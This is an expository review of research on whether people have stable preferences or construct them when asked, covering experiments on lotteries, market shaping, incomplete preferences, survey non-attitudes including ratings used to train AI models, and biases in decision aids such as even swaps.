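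Simonson and his critics can agree about much of this, because a disposition to enjoy something isn't yet a ranking. The economist's sense of taste may have determined that she would like celeriac, and even that she would like it more than parsnips, but not how much she would pay for celeriac or how many minutes she would add to her trip home to get it. The case for inherent preferences is therefore strongest for experiences such as tastes and smells, which people can compare with what they expected. It is weaker for choices like the one between two highway safety programs, because people never learn from experience whether they chose correctly.

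### Why people may never discover what they like

Even if a taste exists, a person has to try something to discover it, and trying it means giving up something else. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) models a person who learns how much she likes an object only by consuming it, and so must weigh enjoyment now against information that will improve later choices. Delaney and colleagues studied how far people take this process in an online game, in which 646 participants spent a budget on bread and ten imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each unit of bread was worth 65 points, and each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points. Participants began with a rough guess at each fruit's value and learned the true value when they bought one unit.

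Participants contradicted their earlier choices less often as the rounds passed, as the discovery hypothesis predicts. But many stopped exploring too soon. Only 16% of those with 10 rounds, and 50% of those with 20, tried everything. Among those with 20 rounds, 42% missed at least one fruit that was better than bread, and 75% bought nothing new in the last five rounds.

The participants' remaining mistakes also tended to be underestimates. Suppose a fruit is worth 55 points but a participant guesses 78. She buys one, sees the true value and goes back to bread. If another fruit is worth 75 but she guesses 45, she may never buy it and so never learn her mistake. Participants' guesses were accurate on average at the start, but after 20 rounds the average guess was about two points too low, counting the fruits they had already tried.

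This experiment shows how people would behave if they had undiscovered tastes. It can't show that they have them, because Delaney and colleagues assigned the values themselves. It also suggests that someone's choices may become stable only because she has stopped trying new things. This weakens a possible argument for the discovery view, that stable choices must mean she has found out what she prefers.

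### Errors that look like preferences

People tend to overvalue a small chance of winning money and undervalue a large one, and they do the reverse with losses. They also seem to give losses more weight than gains. In prospect theory, a leading account of choice under risk, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the first pattern by supposing that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Many economists have treated both patterns as preferences about risk.

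In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether the patterns appear without risk. He showed participants 100 boxes, for example 10 containing $25 and 90 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside. In the version he called a mirror, it paid the total contents of all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is $2.50 for certain. A mirror takes about as much work to evaluate as its lottery, but valuing this one at anything other than $2.50 is a mistake.

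The 184 participants in the main experiment valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. The pattern of over- and undervaluing was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and the apparent aversion to losses was about 80% as strong. People who deviated more on lotteries also tended to deviate more on mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concluded that many supposed risk preferences are mistakes caused by the complexity of lotteries, whose parts take effort to combine into a single value.

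Uri Simonsohn and three colleagues reanalyzed the data and reached a different conclusion, which he summarized on the research methods blog Data Colada. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Confusion alone could produce the pattern, because someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will usually overvalue a mirror worth $2.50 and undervalue one worth $22.50.

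Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the check questions were meant to train participants, whose error rate fell sharply as they worked through them. Even among those who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors was wrong in the direction he had reported. The two sides are partly describing different people, since most of the careful participants valued mirrors correctly and those who didn't mostly erred in that same direction. Experiments that used simple choices instead of valuations have not settled the matter. Ferdinand Vieider found that people chose almost identically between mirrors and between lotteries, while George Wu, one of Simonsohn's coauthors, found large differences.

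Oprea's experiment gives some support to the idea that people have hidden preferences and express them with error. Nearly everyone prefers more money to less, so a participant who values a mirror that pays a certain $2.50 at $6 has surely misreported her preference. Similar systematic errors about lotteries therefore don't show that people lack preferences between lotteries, but the experiment doesn't show that they have them either. An experimenter can calculate the correct value of a mirror, whereas the correct value of a lottery depends on the participant's attitude to risk. If her answers are mostly mistakes, the experimenter can't infer that attitude from them. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) quotes Oprea as saying that he does not claim risk preferences don't exist, only that valuations of lotteries are unlikely to reveal them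 reliably.

Wakker thinks the result supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky meant the theory to describe how people choose, including when they choose irrationally, and based it on general principles of perception that also apply when there is no risk.

A psychologist who believes in construction could also welcome the result, because Oprea attributes the errors to shortcuts that people use to produce an answer. He found that changing the method of elicitation, from a list of choices to the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, affected valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. But the errors were substantially smaller when he used students, trained them more intensively and multiplied the stakes by five. Plott's hypothesis would predict this, although Oprea changed all three at once, so it's unclear which mattered.

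### The shaping hypothesis

Market experience might also give people values they did not have before. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden suggested in 2003 that someone with only a vague idea of what a thing is worth to her will treat the last market price as a hint and move toward it. They call this shaping. It differs from learning about quality from other buyers, because it occurs even when the price contains no information about whether she will like the thing. Tufano writes a simple version as

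a(t) = a(t−1) + θ[p(t−1) − a(t−1)],

where a(t) is the person's ask in round t, p(t−1) is the last price, and θ is a number between 0 and 1. If she asked £4, the price was £8 and θ is 0.25, she asks £5 next time. A simple model of discovery would have the same form, but with her true value v in place of the price. In that model she always moves toward v, whatever price she has seen.

Market discipline and shaping are hard to tell apart because they often push people in the same direction. If a seller values a gamble at £6 but asks £10, and the price is £8, both give her a reason to ask for less. Shaping could even explain the results of Cox and Grether. In a second-price selling auction, the price is the second-lowest ask, so with more than three sellers it is below the median ask. Sellers who move toward the price will lower their asks, especially for long shots, whose value is harder to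 judge. Preference reversals would then become rarer even if nobody had discovered their preferences. Cox and Grether did find that participants asked for more after seeing higher prices.

Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler found that the type of auction can determine whether an anomaly fades, in this case the gap between buyers' bids and sellers' asks. They had groups of ten people trade coffee mugs. In second-price auctions, buyers raised their bids and sellers lowered their asks, so the gap narrowed. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest ask set the price, buyers bid less and sellers asked for more, so the gap grew.

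Tufano looked for shaping in a market that paid students to drink a very unpleasant mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet soft drink. He divided 200 students into 32 small groups, and every student tried a sample first. In each of six rounds, the students stated how much they would have to be paid to drink 60 ml, and the middle answer in the group became the price. Those who had asked for less drank the mixture and received that price.

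The groups drifted apart, although Tufano had formed them at random. If the students had been discovering their own tolerance for vinegar, the groups should have stayed similar. Differences between groups accounted for 17% of the variation in asks in the first round, about what chance would produce, and 57% by the sixth. Students in the same group had become more alike, and the groups had become more different. All the students had tasted the mixture before naming a price, so lack of experience with it is not an obvious explanation. The anchors Tufano had also planned to use, modeled on those of Ariely and colleagues, had no significant effect, so they do not appear to explain the divergence either.

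Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, found a way to observe shaping with almost no market discipline. Their 204 students sold gambles in groups of five or seven, and the middle ask again set the price. In some groups, students did not know that they owned different gambles. The poor gamble paid £9 with a 20% chance and £2 otherwise, so it was worth £3.40 on average. The good one paid £14 with an 80% chance and £7 otherwise, so it was worth £12.60 on average. Isoni and colleagues mixed the owners so that the price had to fall between £7 and £9. Owners of the poor gamble therefore almost always sold at a large profit, owners of the good one almost never sold, and few of either made a costly mistake that market discipline could correct.

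The students' asks still moved toward the market price. Over eight rounds, owners of the poor gamble raised their average ask from £4.64 to £5.67, while asks fell from £4.25 to £3.83 in control groups where everyone owned that gamble. Owners of the good gamble lowered their average ask from £10.91 to £10.09, while asks in the matching control groups fell only from £11.17 to £10.97. Market discipline can't explain these changes, because most of the students had no costly errors to correct.

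### Whether different starting points lead to the same values

Discovery and shaping can lead to different prices when people start from different cues and then trade in separate markets. If each person has a fixed value to discover, the cues should matter less over time and the markets should converge on the same price. If people take their values partly from the market, prices can settle at different levels.

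Isoni and colleagues ran this test in two ways. They moved the students from the mixed groups into groups where everyone owned the same gamble, so that mistakes near the market price now cost money, and compared these groups with the control groups. In another auction in the same sessions, every student owned a long-shot gamble that paid £50 with a 5% chance and £1 otherwise. Before trading, they predicted the price in another group by picking a range from a list. Some students saw a high list, with a middle range of £10 to £14.90, and the others saw a low list, with a middle range of £3.10 to £4. Both lists covered every possible price. The median first ask was £10.05 among students shown the high list and £5.40 among the others. The table gives the average market prices that followed.

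| Gamble | Starting cue | Price in round 1 | Price in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | High list | £10.19 | £6.33 |
| Long shot | Low list | £6.90 | £4.38 |
| Poor gamble | Earlier high prices | £5.53 | £4.42 |
| Poor gamble | None | £4.15 | £3.68 |
| Good gamble | Earlier low prices | £10.55 | £10.33 |
| Good gamble | None | £11.46 | £10.93 |

The gaps narrowed, but more than half of each remained after eight rounds. For the long shot, prices in the high-list groups were still 45% above those in the low-list groups, almost the same percentage as at the start. The evidence is weaker for the other two gambles, whose final differences were only just significant, and only because Isoni and colleagues tested for a difference in the direction they expected. They also showed the lists again just before the last round with the long shot, which might have revived the effect, but prices already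 differed significantly in round 7.

Some of the students' behavior suggests that they had values. When owners of the poor gamble joined a new group, they lowered their average ask from £5.67 to £5.35 before seeing any new price, as if they suspected they had been asking too much. Isoni and colleagues suggest that people reach the market with imprecise preferences, and they reject both the view that people have none and the view that they have exact ones. A person may know only that a gamble is worth between, say, £3 and £5 to her. The market can then correct an ask of £7, but any price within the range may seem acceptable, and an arbitrary cue can determine which one she settles on.

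A defender of Plott could reply that eight rounds are too few. Isoni and colleagues fitted a curve to the long-shot prices and estimated that they were heading toward £6.35 in the high-list groups and £4.75 in the low-list groups, but they were extrapolating from a short series. Researchers could test this reply by running the markets for much longer, without repeating the cues, and letting people play the gambles as they go. If the groups came to agree, that would favor discovery. If people stopped changing their asks while the groups still disagreed, more practice of the same kind would be unlikely to bring them together.

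## The view that people hold some preferences and lack others

Isoni and colleagues suggested that people have only imprecise values for gambles. Someone with an imprecise value for a gamble can still be sure that she prefers it to £2 and prefers £6 to it. Many researchers hold the more general view that people have settled some comparisons before anyone asks and must work out the rest. On this view, asking someone about a comparison reveals her preference if she has already settled it and helps her form one if she hasn't.

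### Basic values

In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described the possible views as a spectrum. At one end, people have an answer ready for any question about what they value. At the other, they have only basic values, such as caring about their health or their children's future, and must infer what these imply for a given question. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they must construct specific preferences from more basic values. While doing so they look for cues, which may come from someone who wants to help or manipulate them.

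Basic values are sometimes enough to determine what a person wants. A man who cares about wildlife and dislikes taxes will want the cheaper of two equally good plans to save a marsh, even if he has never heard of the marsh. But those values aren't enough to determine whether he should pay $20 or $60 a year to save it. To answer that, he has to weigh one value against the other, which he may never have done.

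People can develop some of the preferences they lack through experience. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) write in *Constructing Stable Preferences* that most researchers believe consumers construct preferences when a type of product is new to them and develop more stable ones later. A man buying his first baby stroller doesn't know whether he wants a heavy one, which might be steadier, or a light one, which might be easier to steer. A mother who has already owned a heavy stroller is certain that she wants a light one.

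In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) place goods on a similar continuum. People buy groceries often enough to have a good sense of what they are worth in dollars, but they have less practice with cars and homes, and none with clean air or endangered species. They may care a great deal about a wilderness without having any dollar value for it. In one survey, Toronto residents were willing to pay almost as much to maintain fishing in a small area of Ontario as in all of the province's lakes. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, who ran the survey, thought people were paying for moral satisfaction, which a small good cause provides almost as well as a large one. Gregory and colleagues suggest instead that the residents had no clear dollar value for either.

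### Architects and building codes

Gregory and colleagues conclude that people who design such surveys should think of themselves as architects, who build a value that can be defended, and not as archaeologists, who uncover one that is already there. They were writing about surveys that help to determine how much a polluter must pay in damages. These surveys usually ask each person for a single sum covering the whole loss. Gregory and colleagues propose five requirements for a better method:

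- It should let people consider different kinds of value, such as scenery, rare species and jobs, one at a time.
- It should give people little reason to refuse to answer. In one study, 35% of respondents refused to state a sum or said zero, though on other scales they valued cleaner air highly.
- It should exclude considerations that are legally irrelevant, such as anger at the company that caused a spill.
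- It should separate facts from values, so that people can say what matters to them without having to understand the chemistry.
- It should ask the question that the decision depends on. If the polluter has to pay, the court needs to know how much the loss is worth, not how much a local resident would pay.

To meet these requirements, they propose that an analyst work closely with fewer than 100 people instead of surveying thousands. After a spill in Lake Michigan, for example, small groups of affected people would list everything they cared about. Experts would connect each item to something measurable, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach. The groups would then score each measure from 0 to 100 and judge how much going from 0 to 100 on one scale matters compared with doing so on another. If a group said that scale A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C,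 the analyst would check that the group also considered A eight times as important as C.

The analyst then converts the total score to dollars, using a loss with a known price. If losing a ton of fish costs a fishery $2,000 and counts for 4 points, each point is worth $500, and a total loss of 300 points comes to $150,000. Finally, the analyst varies the groups' judgments to see which ones affect the total most. When groups disagree, the analyst can ask whether they would accept small changes that bring their totals closer together. The sum they agree on may be reasonable, but it would be hard to argue that they already wanted it before the process began.

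Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, also compare eliciting what people want to architecture, and propose a "building code", a set of guidelines for preventing faults in how people construct preferences. If no value existed before the survey, researchers have nothing to compare the answer with, so they can judge only the process that produced it. The five requirements of Gregory and colleagues are all rules for that process.

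Payne and colleagues add that the code has to fit the purpose, which may be to design something or to predict what people will do. The rule about irrelevant considerations is an example. A pollster predicting a vote on cleaning up a lake should let people's anger at the polluter affect their answers, because it will affect their votes, but a court measuring the damage from the spill should exclude that anger.

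*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes an attempt to put the code into practice with two managers of oyster habitats. They learned a method for judging tradeoffs, practiced it on a familiar decision, and applied it to their own problem. The training was meant to prevent the prominence effect, and the managers' final weights seemed free of it. Two people are too few to show that the training works in general. Even if it does, it may have helped the managers form good weights they did not have before.

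### Incomplete preferences and forced choices

Decision theorists can express the intermediate view by dropping the assumption of completeness. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, points out that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if preferences are complete. If they are incomplete, an observer may mistake a forced choice for a preference.

Suppose a woman can become a lawyer for $90,000 a year or a teacher for $60,000. She finds teaching more meaningful, and gives it 8 out of 10 for meaning while giving law 4. She is sure that each point of meaning is worth at least $5,000 a year to her and at most $10,000, but she can't be more exact. If k is the value of a point in thousands of dollars, then

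u(law) = 90 + 4k

u(teaching) = 60 + 8k.

Law is ahead by 110 to 100 when k is 5, but teaching is ahead by 140 to 130 when k is 10. If she prefers one career to another only when it is ahead for every k from 5 to 10, she has no preference between the two. Theorists call this a multi-utility representation because it replaces a single utility function with a set of them. She still has many firm preferences. For example, she would prefer teaching if both careers paid $60,000, and she would prefer law if it paid $120,000.

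If she has to choose today, whatever is on her mind may determine the result. After a meeting about a mortgage she might treat a point of meaning as worth $5,000, and after lunch with a favorite teacher she might treat it as worth $10,000. Both choices are consistent with the preferences she already had. If she uses the same figure in later decisions, the forced choice has filled a gap in her preferences, but if she has forgotten it by the next morning, she gave an answer without forming a lasting preference.

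This version of the view predicts that the way a question is asked should matter only for comparisons the person has not settled, a prediction that a more thorough constructivist would not make. The students Ariely and colleagues studied roughly fit it, since an arbitrary number changed the prices they stated but hardly changed which product they ranked higher.

Surveys that force people to choose may therefore report preferences that people don't have. *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments* compares two versions of a survey about lifestyle programs for patients, one of which let them decline both programs. Cost and expected weight loss mattered most in both versions. Patients showed a preference for groups of five over groups of ten only when they had to choose, so they may have had no preference about group size before the survey. But they preferred an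 elaborate exercise schedule to a general one only when they could decline, which forced choice doesn't explain. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since an effect can be significant in one version and fall just short of significance in the other.

In *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, Hill (2008) argues that people often lack a complete and stable ranking of their options, and that this is rational. She agrees that it is a mistake to favor a treatment that cures 80% of patients over one that fails to cure 20%, but she denies that constructing preferences is generally a mistake of this kind.

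A common objection is that someone with incomplete preferences can lose money. Suppose the woman has an offer to practice law for $91,000. She swaps it for the teaching job, and then swaps the teaching job for a law job at $90,000. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with $1,000 a year less for the same work. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up and refusing the second swap, but then her choices depend on her past offers as well as her current ones. Hill does not think such arguments show that people ought to have complete rankings.

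People may also have no common scale for comparing everything they care about. Walasek and Brown (2023) connect this possibility to Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. The theorem shows that with three or more options, no rule can combine every possible set of voters' rankings into one complete and transitive ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one voter always decide. A person who can rank careers by pay, by meaning and by security, but cannot compare the three on one scale, faces the same problem in combining her own rankings. Walasek and Brown conclude that without a universal scale of value, there are severe limits on how rational an individual's decisions can be.

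### The small-improvement argument

A woman who can't choose between law and teaching might simply find them equally good. Philosophers have an argument against this explanation, which works by slightly improving one of the options. Let A be the law job at $90,000, B the teaching job, and A+ the same law job with an extra $1,000 a year. The argument has four premises:

1. She prefers neither A nor B to the other.
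2. She prefers A+ to A, because it is the same job with more pay.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B, because an extra $1,000 isn't enough to settle the matter.
4. Her preferences are transitive.

Suppose A and B were equally good to her. She prefers A+ to A because of the extra pay, so by transitivity she would also prefer A+ to B. She doesn't, so A and B are not equally good to her. Since she doesn't prefer either one to the other, her preferences are incomplete.

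The example above fits this pattern. The raise adds 1 to the value of law whatever k is, so A+ always has a higher value than A. But when k is 10, teaching still has a higher value than A+, 140 to 131, and law would need a raise of more than $10,000 to exceed teaching for every k. If she had been exactly indifferent, one extra dollar would have made her prefer law.

A+, the option with the extra $1,000, was invented only to test how she regards the two real options. Some decision aids also ask about invented options, usually to find out how much of one thing a person would give up for another.

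### Uncertainty, vagueness and parity

One objection is that the woman may have a complete ranking but be unsure what it is. Similarly, someone who lifts two suitcases and can't tell which is heavier will probably still be unable to tell after adding a pair of socks to one of them, even though both suitcases have definite weights.

The random utility model can produce the same pattern. Suppose she values A and B equally and the raise is worth 0.1 units to her. She will always take A+ over A, because any mistake she makes about life as a lawyer affects both equally. But if she judges law and teaching with the usual random error, she will choose A+ over B only about 52% of the time. Someone watching her hesitate would think she satisfied all the premises, although she had a definite value for each career.

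The philosopher Ruth Chang replies with cases in which uncertainty is a less likely explanation. Someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find neither tastier, and may also not find a slightly more fragrant coffee tastier than the tea. She is the authority on how the drinks taste to her, so it is hard to say what she could be missing. The reply is weaker for careers. The woman comparing law and teaching has never done either, and she might learn a good deal about which she prefers from a year in a classroom.

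John Broome, another philosopher, thinks the trouble is that "better" is vague. Just as a man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, there may be no definite answer to whether A+ is better than B. The claim that A+ is better would then be neither true nor false, and the argument works only if it is false. Broome also argues that vagueness rules out the kind of incomparability the argument is supposed to establish. If it is false that teaching is better than law, but not false that law is better than teaching, he thinks law is better. Other philosophers have disputed this principle.

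The formulas for the two careers fit Broome's view just as well as they fit incomplete preferences. One can treat each value of k as an acceptable way of making "better" precise. Each value gives a complete ranking, but the rankings differ, and nothing determines which is right. We can't tell from her choices alone whether she has a gap in her preferences or a complete but vague ranking.

Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but she denies that they are incomparable. She says they are "on a par", which she regards as a fourth way two things can compare. She starts with a law job that pays $20,000, which is clearly worse than teaching, and raises the pay by $1,000 at a time. If a raise that small can never turn two comparable jobs into incomparable ones, law at $90,000 must still be comparable with teaching. A defender of vagueness can answer that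 similar reasoning would prove that nobody is bald, since losing one hair never makes a man bald, but Chang thinks the two cases are different.

These disagreements affect what elicitation could achieve. If the woman is unsure of her ranking, better questions or a trial period might reveal it. If her ranking is vague, or the careers are on a par, she could know everything about both careers and herself and still have no preference to reveal, so she would have to settle the matter by deciding.

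### Experiments on indecision

Someone who is indifferent between two options has no reason to pay for more time to choose. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used this idea in an experiment with lotteries, in which participants could postpone their commitment at a small cost. They concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". They also found that participants' risk aversion was broadly the same when the analysis allowed for incompleteness.

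But people with complete preferences sometimes pay to postpone a choice too. A diner who prefers fish to steak today may want to wait until tomorrow before ordering tomorrow's dinner, in case her preference changes. Postponing shows that a person values flexibility, but it is evidence of incomplete preferences only if they are the reason she values it.

Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, looked for choices that no model with complete preferences could explain. They studied a kind of incompleteness that arises when people can't settle on a single probability for an event. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if someone draws a red ball from an urn, and a woman thinks the chance of red is between 40% and 60%. If she has Bewley preferences, she prefers one bet to another only if it is better for every probability in that range. She will prefer a 65% chance of $10 to the ticket,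 and the ticket to a 35% chance. She has no preference between the ticket and a chance between 40% and 60%.

If her preferences were complete, there would normally be one exact probability, say 48%, at which she was indifferent, and raising or lowering it by a percentage point would settle her choice. With Bewley preferences, there is a wide range of probabilities over which small improvements don't settle it, just as in the argument about the two careers. Cettolin and Riedl report evidence that people have incomplete preferences of this kind. A rival explanation for some undecided behavior is that people like to leave a choice to chance, which they might do even if they could rank all the bets.

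In *Indecisiveness*, Qiu (2019) models people who have incomplete preferences and try to complete them when they have to choose. An experiment supported the model. It measured indecisiveness with a method that gives people an incentive to answer truthfully. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, planned to let people defer some of their choices in a series of lists, so that each person's answers would give a range of values instead of a single one. If people do have gaps in their preferences, a range is more informative than a single price because it shows how wide the gap is.

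### Answers from people who have no opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when researchers asked the same people about some political issues twice, months apart, the two sets of answers were only weakly related. Many people seemed to be answering almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People with no opinion may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

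Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that non-attitudes also affect the training of AI language models. In a common method, people rate or compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to give responses that the second predicts people will prefer. This works as intended only if the ratings express real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues propose placing ratings on a scale that runs from non-attitudes, which contain no information about a person's values, through constructed preferences, which contain some, to genuine preferences. They treat errors caused by the rating task as a separate category.

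They tried out these categories on 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which one person had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
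| Measurement error | 4 | Scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Scores of 63 and 85 for agreeing that an insurrection's leader can't be a good person |

These numbers cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish a non-attitude from a constructed preference mainly by asking whether the content gives people any plausible basis for a preference. Their finding that all the inconsistencies about generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from this definition.

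In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. When two prompts were equivalent, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Raters who were more consistent than the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

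That result shows that it matters which raters developers include, but not that the new verdicts are closer to what people value. Someone who rates every dangerous-sounding prompt between 90 and 100 can never give the same prompt two ratings 15 points apart, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Strict raters may therefore look more consistent partly because their ratings are near the top of the scale, and removing inconsistent raters may remove lenient ones with real opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve models trained on the ratings.

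### Why consistent answers may not come from an earlier preference

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks miss some problems. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, each may answer consistently for months. Both have real preferences, but a researcher who averages their ratings will combine answers to two different questions.

People can also be consistent about a quantity for which they had no value. In a 1979 study that Gregory and colleagues describe, people judged how serious a loss to society a death from each of 34 causes would be, compared with a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.94, but both groups gave almost the same multiples of the standard, although one standard was 100 times the other. The first group rated a death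 caused by alcohol at 0.91 times the standard and the second rated it at 0.89 times, which implies losses of $910,000 and $8,900.

The dollar values within each group were orderly, like the prices that Ariely and colleagues collected, and only the comparison between groups showed how much they depended on the starting number. The order of the causes was much more stable, so people may well have had opinions about which deaths were more serious but none about what those deaths were worth in dollars.

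Practice in choosing can also make people consistent. Hoeffler and Ariely had 84 students evaluate unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and the number of points they earned for listening. Some students only read descriptions of the noises, and others also heard them. Two more groups chose between pairs of noises. One group had easy choices, in which one noise was plainly the better option, while the other had to make tradeoffs. Everyone then made all 45 possible pairwise choices among ten new noises.

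Students who had faced tradeoffs developed stable preferences fastest. In two further studies, making a choice and making repeated choices also made preferences more stable. The students may have been discovering how much noise they could tolerate, or they may have settled on a rule and kept to it. Either way, much of their consistency came from the experiment, and someone who met them only afterward could easily have thought they had always had these preferences.

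The method that Gregory and colleagues recommend has the same effect by design. If a group's judgments imply that one scale matters eight times as much as another and the group disagrees with that ratio, the analyst can have them reconsider until the numbers match their judgment. Their final answers will be consistent whether or not they had any such weights in mind beforehand. To test whether they did, researchers could randomly assign similar people to start with different questions and see whether they reach the same weights. Agreement would be good evidence only if the analysts had not steered everyone toward the same answer.

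## Decision aids that ask about hypothetical alternatives

A decision aid is a procedure that helps someone choose by asking questions and working out what the answers imply. Many aids include questions about hypothetical options, because the attributes of real options often vary together. Someone looking for a flat may find that every flat near her office is expensive and every cheap one is far away. If she takes an expensive one, her choice shows that the short commute was worth the extra rent to her, but not how much more she would have paid for it. Measuring that requires questions about hypothetical flats whose rent and commute vary separately.

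She may have no settled rate at which she would exchange rent for time, but the aid will produce one anyway.

### Even swaps

In *Even swaps*, Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa (1998) proposed a method that needs no formula, and they included it in their book *Smart Choices* the next year. In an even swap, a person imagines that one attribute of an option has changed, and then adjusts another attribute until she likes the altered option exactly as much as the original. Once all the options are equal in some attribute, she can ignore it. She continues until one option is at least as good as the others in every remaining attribute.

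Suppose a renter is choosing between flat A, which costs £900 a month and has a 40-minute commute, and flat B, which costs £1,000 a month and has a 20-minute commute. She can imagine making the commutes equal and compare the rents, or imagine making the rents equal and compare the commutes.

| She answers in | Her answer | Flat A becomes | Flat B | Better flat | Implied value of a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
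| Money | A commute 20 minutes shorter is worth £80 | £980, 20 minutes | £1,000, 20 minutes | A | £4 |
| Minutes | £100 more in rent needs 15 minutes off the commute | £1,000, 25 minutes | £1,000, 20 minutes | B | £6.67 |

Flat B costs £5 more for each minute it saves. She values a minute at less than £5 when she answers in money, so she should take A, but at more than £5 when she answers in minutes, so she should take B. Scale compatibility predicts a gap in this direction, because an attribute counts for more when she answers in its units.

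Her answers are consistent with an exact price that the questions distort. If she gives an attribute about 1.29 times too much weight whenever she answers in units of that attribute, her real price is about £5.16 a minute, which gives £4 when divided by 1.29 and about £6.67 when multiplied by it. B would then be the better flat by a small margin. But her answers are also consistent with having no exact price and finding anything from £4 to £6.67 a minute acceptable. In that case neither flat is a mistake, and the choice of question determined a price that she had not settled on herself.

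### Path dependence

Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016), in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, tested whether this happens with real people. In their experiment, the sequence of swaps that participants followed systematically affected which option they chose. The researchers call this path dependence and attribute it to two small biases, scale compatibility and loss aversion, that add up over successive swaps. Loss aversion here means giving extra weight to whichever attribute gets worse in the swap.

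*Path Dependence in Operational Research* (2016), a talk about this work, illustrates how a bias can build up. Suppose three attributes matter equally to someone, but she doubles the weight of whichever one she answers in. She compares the first attribute with the second, answering in the first, and says the first matters twice as much. She then compares the second with the third, answering in the second, and says the second matters twice as much. An analyst who multiplies these ratios will conclude that her weights are 4:2:1, which makes the first attribute seem four times as important as the third, even though each answer was off by only a factor of two.

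In the same example, her first two answers are consistent but give the wrong weights. A third question corrects this. If she also compares the third attribute with the first, answering in units of the third, she will say that the third matters twice as much. Her three answers now contradict one another, but the weights that fit them best are 1 : 1 : 1, because each attribute has been the unit once and the biases cancel.

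Other experiments have found similar effects in methods that calculate weights explicitly. In 1993 Philippe Delquié had people adjust one attribute until two options were equally attractive, and then adjust the other attribute to restore the same balance. Their answers differed systematically depending on which attribute they adjusted. *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, 2026) describes this work and reports two larger experiments.

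In one of them, 336 people considered apartments that differed in rent, distance to work and distance to a shopping center. Each participant made trade-offs in two logically equivalent ways, comparing the other attributes once with the attribute she considered most important and once with the one she considered least important. Participants' second-ranked attribute received an average weight of 0.272 in one version and 0.331 in the other. Both averages come from the same people, so differences in taste can't explain the gap.

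In Sun's other experiment, 283 people answered questions about water filters. In one version they raised the more important attribute from its worst level until two filters were equally attractive, and in the other they lowered it from its best level. The average weight of that attribute hardly changed, from 0.65 to 0.63, and the difference was only just significant in a one-sided test. But individual people's weights changed by as much as 0.43, and which filter ranked first also differed significantly between the versions. The starting level can therefore greatly change the advice a particular person receives, even when it hardly changes the average weight.

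Path dependence can arise without bias. Hämäläinen and Lahtinen (2016), in *Path dependence in Operational Research*, identify seven sources of it, one of which is that people learn as they go. A question about commuting may remind the flat-hunter that she reads on the train, which is a good reason to mind a long journey less. If another sequence of questions never brings this up, she will reach a different answer without making an error either time. The remedies researchers have proposed deal with bias and would not remove this kind of difference.

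### Making the biases cancel

Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin (2020), in *On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases*, propose four techniques. None of them requires the person to resist a bias or the analyst to correct her numbers. They arrange the questions so that errors in one direction offset errors in the other:

- **Virtual reference alternative.** The analyst invents an option with middling attributes and has the person adjust every real option toward it, so that each one gains in some respects and loses in others.
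- **Auxiliary measuring stick.** The analyst adds an attribute that is the same for every option, and the person gives all her answers in it. Scale compatibility then inflates an attribute that can't favor any of them.
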